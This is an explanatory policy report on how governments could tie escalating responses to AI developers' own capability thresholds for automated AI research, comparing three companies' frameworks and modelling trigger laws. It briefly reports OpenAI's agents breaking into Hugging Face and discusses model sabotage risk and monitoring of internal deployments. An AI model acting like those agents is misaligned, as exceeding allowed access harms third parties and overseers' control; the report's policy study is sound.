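# Linking government responses to AI developers' own capability thresholds

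## What are capability thresholds and government escalation rungs?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for, which levels of capability it considers dangerous, and what it will do if a model reaches those levels. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. These frameworks began as voluntary promises. Governments have started to work out their own responses to dangerous models, which can range from a request for information to an order to stop. A government can act when a model reaches a level defined in a company's framework, and it can also decide to make the company's promises binding.

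A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a developer's framework calls for specified safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as stronger security for its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model, which a thief could copy), limits on who may use it, or a halt to its release or further development.

### How an if-then commitment works

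In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) gives the example of a developer promising tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

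For the biological part of that example, the developer first tests the model. It may compare the model's answers to questions written with biologists against experts' answers, or run an "uplift trial", which measures how much better novices do with the model's help. It then compares the results with its threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that set the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy such weapons. If the results reach the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards that its framework lists for it. If they fall short, the developer keeps its ordinary protections in place and tests again as its models improve.

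Tests do not always show whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). A law that attaches a duty to "reaching" a threshold would have to specify whether the duty applies when a developer takes such a precaution without confirming that the model has reached the threshold.

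Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares capability thresholds with several alternatives. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of the harm itself. Aviation regulators use decades of failure data to set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI developers have almost no comparable data. Some developers instead define outcomes they want to prevent and test whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one of them. Capability thresholds have become the most common type because developers can test for them now and because they track danger more closely than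 computation does. However, they don't account for how likely anyone is to misuse a capability or how much harm would follow.

### From one framework to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more companies joined later.

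The commitments are voluntary but fairly specific about what a framework should contain. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, sets out the full text. The companies promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to define them with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". They also promise, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* reports that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds.

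The companies were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty signatories had done so. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu; IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine large developers, found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (the new name of Zhipu), and urged Mistral to publish a full one. A law that relied entirely on companies' own thresholds would have none to use for developers without a framework.

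The twelve published frameworks also differ in what they contain. METR looked for nine elements in each of them:

| Element | Frameworks with it, of twelve | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
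| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full ability | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability arrangements | 12 | none |
| A policy for updating the framework | 12 | none |

The row on full ability usually gets too little attention. A model can look harmless because testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, and a developer that compares that result with a strict threshold will wrongly conclude that it doesn't need to act.

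These counts date from December 2025, and the rows on halting are probably the most outdated. The Future of Life Institute judged in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Companies also revise their frameworks often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's between September 2023 and late 2026. Thresholds also differ between companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes them as ad hoc, with little justification, and points out that one company's protections do less good when its competitors lack comparable ones.

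### A ladder of government responses

A government can also respond in stages. A rung is one stage in a graded series of government responses, each stricter than the one below, and a trigger is the event that moves a government or a developer to the next rung or set of duties. A simple ladder has four rungs:

1. **Confidential notice.** The developer tells a named government office that a model has reached a threshold and hands over the test results. Work on the model continues and the public learns nothing.
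2. **Outside examination.** Government experts, or a body that the government approves, test the model themselves and inspect the safeguards around it.
3. **Mandatory safeguards.** The government orders particular protections, for example stronger security for the weights or a limit on which staff may run the model, and can penalise a developer that fails to put them in place.
4. **Order to halt.** The developer must stop releasing, using or developing the model until it meets stated conditions.

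The rungs are ordered by how much each would harm a company if used needlessly. A needless notice means a few days of paperwork, so a government can demand one on weak evidence. A needless halt could make the company lose a product, and perhaps its lead over competitors, so the government should want much better evidence first. The lower rungs help produce that evidence. If examiners on the second rung find that outsiders could steal the weights, that finding can trigger the third.

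This four-rung ladder is an illustration, and no government has adopted it in this form. The European Union has something close. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act start on 2 August 2026 and include requests for information, access to models and recalls. The United States has acted without a ladder. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's model Fable 5 suspended in June 2026, within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The order imposed all or most of the top rung in one step, using a power created for a different purpose.

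### Why automated AI research is the hard case

Automated AI R&D is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering needed to produce better ones. METR counts it, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks, among the three most common threat models in the frameworks, although only six of the twelve frameworks name it as a covered risk (those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon).

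For a biological threshold, the release of a model is a natural checkpoint. Most people who might misuse the model cannot access it before then unless they steal it, so the developer can test it first and the government can ask to see the results. Automated research does not require a release. The developer runs the model on its own computers to improve the next one, and may do so for months before any customer sees either. Filters that refuse dangerous requests do little here, because the requests come from the company's own researchers and are part of the work it wants done. An order that suspends public access, like the one against Fable 5, would not affect this research.

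Time is the other difficulty. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues treat a dramatic acceleration of AI progress as one plausible path to 2030, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, though they also think progress could slow or plateau. Suppose a government needs six months to move from notice to mandatory safeguards, and AI has doubled the pace of research inside the company. In those six months the developer makes what used to be a year's progress, and the examiners' report describes a model the company has already replaced. The doubling is an invented figure, but any speedup from AI would leave the government less time to respond to the capability that triggered the escalation.

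Outsiders therefore need access to a developer's internal work, which the developer must grant or a law must require. Some such access exists. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an independent assessment, published by METR in November 2026, of how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic. A single assessment at one company falls far short of routine notice to a government.

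### Two directions of linkage

A company's if-then commitment and a government's ladder can connect in either direction.

In one, **a threshold set by the company triggers a duty set by the state**. Suppose a developer concludes that its new model has reached the threshold for automated AI R&D in the developer's own framework. If a statute requires any developer that reaches such a conclusion to notify a government office within a fixed number of days, the developer is on the first rung. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to do this voluntarily, by committing to tell the authorities when its models cross risk thresholds.

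In the other, **a state rung triggers a company safeguard**. The government decides, on its own evidence, that the situation calls for mandatory safeguards. It then orders each developer to carry out the safeguards that the developer's framework already prescribes for the relevant capability level, rather than drafting a list itself.

Each direction relies on the company's own framework, so flaws in the framework weaken the government's response. A duty triggered by company thresholds has no effect under the three frameworks in METR's table that have none, and it takes effect late where a company has set its threshold high. An order to carry out company safeguards can require only what the company has written down. If the government reached its highest rung and told all developers to follow their own rules for halting development, it would have nothing to enforce under four of the twelve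 frameworks in the December 2025 count.

Both are forms of co-regulation, in which companies write part of the rules and the state approves, supervises or enforces them. Co-regulation differs from self-regulation, where a company can drop its own rule without legal consequence, and from ordinary regulation, where the state writes the whole rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues for a similar approach under the motto "trust but verify", which means building on what the industry knows and setting up robust ways to check its safety claims independently.

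### Compliance and adequacy

A check on a developer's framework can assess compliance, which is whether the developer follows the framework, or adequacy, which is whether following it would lower risk to an acceptable level. The Seoul commitments already separate the two. Under them, companies are to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders play in assessing the framework's "adequacy" and in assessing "adherence" to it.

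A developer can comply with an inadequate framework or violate an adequate one. Suppose a framework says only that the company will "consider additional measures" once a model can automate research. If the company holds one meeting and decides against any measures, it has complied in full. Suppose another company promises to keep such a model on isolated computers, then lets half its staff run it from their laptops. That company has violated its framework, even though the framework itself may be adequate.

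There is little evidence on either compliance or adequacy. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report that outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standardised external audit exists. On adequacy, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, compared with a median of about 18%. Much of the typical framework's shortfall therefore came from omitting practices that other developers already used. The study also found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a planned response would be enough or whether the company had kept the commitment.

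Vague wording thus weakens both checks, even when the law requires developers to follow their frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but a court enforcing such a duty can hold a company only to what it wrote.

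## What have developers promised to do when AI automates AI research?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI R&D in their frameworks, but progress fast enough to cross Anthropic's threshold can still be well short of OpenAI's. A government that adopted these thresholds would be adopting three different rules, so their exact wording matters.

Anthropic's current version took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's dates from 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and a month later *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite of the framework was under way. No replacement seems to have followed by early December. OpenAI was still using the old ratings on 5 November,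 when it released a hacking model to vetted customers and rated it "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

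### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one threshold for automated AI R&D and two tests for it. Meeting either is enough.

To meet the replacement test, Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which under the policy means within a factor of five.

The acceleration test has three conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The baseline is the pace without significant help from AI, and the new rate must be double both the pace Anthropic would have expected and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models. Second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power. Third, the trend must look likely to lead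 to still greater acceleration if it continues.

To "double the rate" of progress is to fit two normal years of progress into one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computation as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Its effective scale grows 3 × 3 = 9 times in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 times in two. Doubling the rate would therefore mean growing about 81 times in a year, rather than 18. A company whose researchers become twice as productive may fall far short of this, because doubling what goes into research doesn't always double what comes out. The February 2026 version didn't specify whether the rate referred to capabilities or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant capabilities. The February version also compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024, while the current one names no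 years.

Once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to:

- complete its "moonshot" research projects on protecting models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or by the models themselves;
- examine systematically how its model Claude tends to behave, partly by studying the model's internal workings;
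- find ways around its own filters more effectively than the outsiders whom it pays to look for them;
- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party.

Nothing on this list requires Anthropic to stop training or to withhold a model. Some of the work was well under way before the question became pressing. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company completed the work on finding holes in its filters, after comparing an automated system with several months of outside submissions.

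The policy separately recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor its own insiders, including the chief executive, could use its products or steal its weights to make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It should also be able to argue that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own. Its security would need to be roughly at "SL4", the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. SL4 is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable state hackers.

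Anthropic says it cannot commit to the measures in that column on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the version that introduced this split, says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises the company would not follow. It also raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

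The firmest duties left in the policy concern disclosure. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from automated R&D than any it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, even if it never releases the model. If a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and the published copy omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, Anthropic must give an outside reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days.

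### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists "AI self-improvement" among its tracked risk categories and divides it into two levels. OpenAI rates a model High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. At this level, OpenAI promises stronger security controls.

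The Critical level means fully automated AI R&D. OpenAI would accept either of two signs that a model had reached it. One is an AI agent that does a research scientist's work better than humans. The other is a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in about four weeks, a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI would have to sustain that pace for several months.

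At the Critical threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This is the firmest promise in the three frameworks, but OpenAI itself decides what the standard is and when it has met it. One example of how this can work in practice comes from cybersecurity, where OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that the model Astra had reached Critical and set out stronger safeguards for its release.

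Since the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI has also adopted measures that apply to its internal work regardless of a model's self-improvement rating. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. These measures help protect against a model misbehaving while it does research, but they don't limit how much research it does.

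### Google DeepMind's two levels

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, had two thresholds for machine learning R&D, which it called critical capability levels. The acceleration level applied once Google had used a model to speed up AI development and progress had become substantially faster than its historical rate. The framework did not specify how much faster, or which years the historical rate covered. The automation level applied to a model that could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. The automation level is stricter on cost than Anthropic's threshold, which a model can meet while costing up to five times as much as the staff. It is also a higher bar than OpenAI's High level, where the model only assists.

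The framework recommended security protections in line with RAND's third level at the acceleration stage and its fourth at the automation stage. The deployment measure is a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind (2025) extended this requirement from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that reach the advanced machine learning R&D levels. This extension makes sense because a company can automate research without releasing anything.

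Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework keeps critical levels for machine learning R&D and puts them in the same chapter as misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges the update an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company.

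| | Anthropic, v3.4 | OpenAI, v2 | Google DeepMind, v3.0 wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | One, with two alternative tests | Two: High and Critical | Two: acceleration and automation |
| Speed of progress | Double the baseline, observed or expected | Five times the 2024 pace, for several months (Critical) | "Substantially" faster than before |
| Baseline | Pace without significant AI contributions | 2024 | Historical rates, no years given |
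| Ability to replace staff | All research scientists and engineers | A research scientist agent better than humans (Critical) | Any team working on improving AI |
| Security | Advanced security research; SL4 only as an industry recommendation | High standard, then Critical standard | RAND level 3, then level 4 |
| Deployment and development | Logging, testing and reviewed Risk Reports; delay only in certain competitive situations | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | Safety case before launch or large internal use |
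| Firmness | Reporting is a duty; most safeguards are plans | Duty, with an exception for rivals' conduct | Largely recommendations |

Legislators should look first at the difference in speed. A company making two years' progress in one would be at Anthropic's threshold but moving at less than half the pace OpenAI requires for Critical. The baselines will also diverge over time. OpenAI's is fixed at 2024, so all acceleration since then counts towards its threshold, whereas Anthropic has to estimate how fast it would be moving today without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

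### How competitor clauses work

A competitor clause lets a developer relax a safeguard if rivals release similar models without it. OpenAI's framework has such a clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its protections stronger than the rival's.

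Anthropic's policy works in the opposite direction, starting without a general duty to delay and adding one in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated R&D threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall standard of protection, and will delay until it does.

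When rivals are plainly reckless, the two clauses have much the same effect, and both companies may continue with less protection than they would like. The clauses differ when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is usually the case. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards, because it can't use its exception without confirming the facts. Anthropic isn't bound by its promise to delay, which applies only when there is clear evidence about competitors. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

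The condition that Anthropic be in the lead will also be hard to meet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile write-up of his essay. If that is right, Anthropic could rarely show that no competitor was about to catch up.

If Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risk others already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

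Google DeepMind has made a broader reservation. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, the company said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The framework set no test for when that would apply and didn't require an announcement.

### What the companies say about where they stand

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, again placed its models below the threshold. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports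 the model's safety tests, still found no sustained doubling of progress attributable to AI, but estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

The same month, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI R&D Claude "leads", meaning it does the work under human supervision. The figure was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

On 5 November, METR, an outside group, published findings from 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. More computing power for training did not cause the speed-up. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80%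 of it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could have given other developers a roadmap for going faster.

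Five days later, in an amendment to its IPO prospectus, Anthropic said it had met the threshold (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, put that model below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

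Both statements can be true, because the policy counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has seen. But the duty to obtain outside review and the promises to delay apply to a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Read literally, the policy lets Anthropic declare the threshold met without having a model that triggers these commitments.

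*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes voluntary measures Anthropic has since taken that go beyond the policy. Freedom Bunker's account lists a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model and a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the frontier may work on its successors. Anthropic says no safety incident prompted the delay. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait.

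OpenAI said in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Over half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). As described, the intern looks much more like the assistant in the High definition than the autonomous researcher in the Critical one. Astra's Critical rating doesn't settle which definition applies, because it is for cybersecurity and OpenAI rates self-improvement separately.

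The only statement from Google is a remark by an employee, Logan Kilpatrick. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". The remark isn't a finding under the framework, and "early signs" could describe almost any level of automation.

### Why one measure can jump while the threshold stays uncrossed

The companies measured all of these figures themselves, and they measured different things. Anthropic's index is the share of research work that Claude leads. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), well short of double. By this simple arithmetic, the dramatic rise from 1% to 26% in six months isn't enough by itself to cross Anthropic's speed threshold.

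Reports of personal productivity can mislead even more. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity. Even if the figures were exact, the work as a whole could speed up far less. For example, if AI made half the work 12 times as fast but didn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast, because the slow half would take as long as before.

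Under version 3.4, Anthropic's current wording, the threshold would also remain uncrossed if AI dramatically sped up research while something else, such as a shortage of computing power, slowed it down by as much, so that progress looked steady from outside. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend could continue and that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. This is defensible, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research, creating opportunities for sabotage, and still be below the threshold. A separate threshold in the policy, for models that a company relies on heavily and that might undermine its work, covers part of that risk.

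OpenAI's speed test is met only after progress has run at five times the 2024 rate for several months, which reduces the risk of mistaking one lucky breakthrough for a trend. But three months at that rate equals fifteen months of progress at the 2024 rate, and all of it would occur before the speed test alone required OpenAI to halt.

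## How could a company's threshold trigger duties to the state, and why do it that way?

If a law made OpenAI report only once it had met its own test for acceleration, the government would learn of the acceleration months late. How early it learns depends on how the trigger is worded. Drafters have to decide which event starts the duty, who determines that it has occurred, how soon the developer must report it, what the developer must do next, and what happens if the developer fails to report.

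### The parts of a trigger

The latest reasonable trigger for the duty is the developer's own finding that a model has reached the threshold. The finding is easy to prove because the developer will have a record of it, but the duty never applies if the developer never makes the finding. The law also has to specify what must reach the threshold. A law that referred to "a model" reaching it might have required nothing of Anthropic in November 2026, when the company declared its threshold met but still rated its newest released model below it.

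The duty can start earlier, when the developer can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to act before a dangerous capability is confirmed: such capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and testers can miss them. The paper defines frontier models as those that could have dangerous capabilities, whether or not anyone has shown that they do. The drawback is that developers may eventually be unable to rule out the threshold for any new model, and Anthropic was already finding this hard in February 2026. This trigger is therefore better suited to requiring a short notice than a halt.

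The duty can start earlier still if the law ties it to an early-warning test, a set of tasks that the developer can run cheaply and often. The test has an alert line some way below the threshold, and the law can treat any score above that line as the event that triggers the duty. Nobody has to form a judgement, and the score is on file. But these tests go out of date quickly. A model may have seen the tasks in training, or all new models may clear the line, so that an alert is no longer very informative. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to replace the metric behind a threshold, as well as adjust its value.

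The law can also attach the duty to something the developer does, such as switching on a safeguard that its framework reserves for the threshold. Several developers switched on such safeguards in 2025 as a precaution against biological misuse. An inspector can easily check whether a safeguard is running. But if this is the only trigger, it discourages caution, because a developer can delay the report by delaying the safeguard. The law can remove that incentive by letting an early-warning score trigger the duty too.

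A phrase like "a developer that determines" lets management decide whether a threshold has been reached. A stricter law would cover what the developer knew or should reasonably have known, so that a court could find that the threshold had been reached even if nobody had signed a determination. The law can also give the duty to a named person. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) propose that a firm's compliance director be required to tell the regulator whenever management overrules the compliance staff, and be criminally liable for failing to do so. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be the head of safety testing, unless the law gave the whole decision to an outside body.

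The deadline for notifying the state should depend on how far research can advance before the notice arrives. At OpenAI's Critical level, AI would deliver a generation's worth of improvement in about four weeks, so a notice sent after 30 days could describe an already outdated model. A 72-hour deadline avoids this but leaves little time for analysis. One solution is to require the raw results within 72 hours and the developer's interpretation within 30 days.

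The duty that a threshold triggers should match the strength of the evidence and shouldn't feel like a punishment. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend an "enforcement pyramid", in which regulators start with persuasion and turn to harsher measures when firms don't cooperate. But a developer can move up the ladder of government responses without having done anything wrong, because its model has become more capable. If the notice that brings in examiners could also lead to a fine, developers would have good reason not to send it. The law can avoid this by reserving fines for concealment, late notice and broken orders.

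If a law punishes only the failure to report a finding, a reluctant developer is safest making no finding. A default rule removes this advantage by giving the developer a fixed time to decide whether it has reached the threshold, and treating the threshold as reached if it hasn't decided by then. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest default rules for firms that don't write their own, and note that the state can deliberately make its defaults unattractive so that firms prefer to write rules that suit them better. For an AI developer without a framework, the default could be a threshold written by the government.

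### One test result under two laws

Suppose that Larch, an invented developer, uses its newest model only for its own research. Larch's framework sets the threshold for automated AI R&D at a doubling of the pace of progress. The framework also includes an early-warning test of 40 research tasks, each of which would take a skilled person several days. Completing 20 triggers an alert. The model completes 23, and Larch's staff disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

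Under a weak law, a developer must notify a government office within 30 days of determining that a model has reached a threshold. The chief executive makes the determination, and the notice has no further consequences. The only offence is hiding a determination.

Under a strong law, the duty starts when the model scores above the alert line, when Larch concludes in writing that it can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold, or when Larch uses a safeguard reserved for that threshold, whichever comes first. The head of safety testing must send the notice within 72 hours and is personally liable for withholding it. Examiners arrive within ten days. If Larch hasn't shown by day 30 that the model is below the threshold, the law treats the threshold as reached, and the office can make the safeguards in Larch's framework compulsory.

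| Day | Weak trigger | Strong trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model scores 23. No duty arises. | The model scores 23. The 72-hour clock starts. |
| 3 | Larch prepares a second, harder test. | The office receives the scores and a list of the model's current uses (confidential notice). |
| 10 | Larch turns on extra logging as a precaution and tells nobody outside. | Larch turns on extra logging. Examiners start work (outside examination). |
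| 24 | The second test gives a mixed result. | The examiners' own run gives 21. They find that 300 staff can copy the weights. |
| 30 | Larch puts off a decision until it has more data. | Larch can't show that the model is below the threshold. The office orders it to cut access to 40 people by day 44 (mandatory safeguards). |
| 45 | The model starts designing its successor's training. | Larch has missed the deadline. The office bars it from using the model for research (order to halt). |
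| 52 | The work continues. | Larch cuts access to 40 people, and the office lifts the bar. |
| 90 | Larch's data show that progress has doubled. The chief executive determines that the model has reached the threshold. | The same data confirm the doubling. The safeguards are already in place. |
| 120 | The office receives its first notice. | The office has known about the model for 117 days. |

The two cases diverge on day 3, before anyone knows what the score means. If the model has doubled the pace of progress throughout, Larch makes 234 days of ordinary progress in the 117 days between the two notices. Shortening the deadline to 72 hours would recover little of this, because the weak law would still not require notice until day 93. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the chief executive's determination. So the choice of triggering event matters much more here than the number of days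 allowed for the notice.

Now suppose the score was misleading, because eight of the tasks the model completed had leaked into its training data and it could actually do only 15. Under the weak law, this error places no burden on Larch. Under the strong one, Larch hosts examiners for weeks, and if they work slowly, the day-30 default imposes safeguards on a harmless model. False alarms could also overwhelm the office. If ten developers each ran such a test weekly and 5% of the runs gave a false alert, the office would receive 26 needless notices a year. A strong trigger therefore needs a quick way to end the duties it sets off, such as a rule that releases the developer within days of the examiners agreeing that the alert was false.

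### Why build on the company's own plan?

A government could avoid these difficulties by setting its own threshold, usually based on the computation used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains why such thresholds go out of date. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Automated research makes a threshold even harder to define. If a model above it discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a powerful successor below it, lawmakers have to decide whether the successor counts. Such ambiguities also give developers room to keep their models just under the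 threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead, for instance those that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development. A spending threshold determines which companies the law covers, but it doesn't show when one of them has built something dangerous. A law could combine the two approaches, using spending to select the developers and their own thresholds to time the duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the value of regulation comes from gathering evidence before anyone agrees on which properties are dangerous, which is a reason to prefer an early trigger.

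The older case for relying on a company's plan comes from outside AI. Ayres and Braithwaite call their version enforced self-regulation, an idea Braithwaite first set out in *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982). Each firm writes rules for its own business, and the regulator approves them or sends them back. The firm's own inspectors do most of the checking, while the regulator makes sure the inspectors are independent and strict. Breaking the rules is an offence, even though the firm wrote them.

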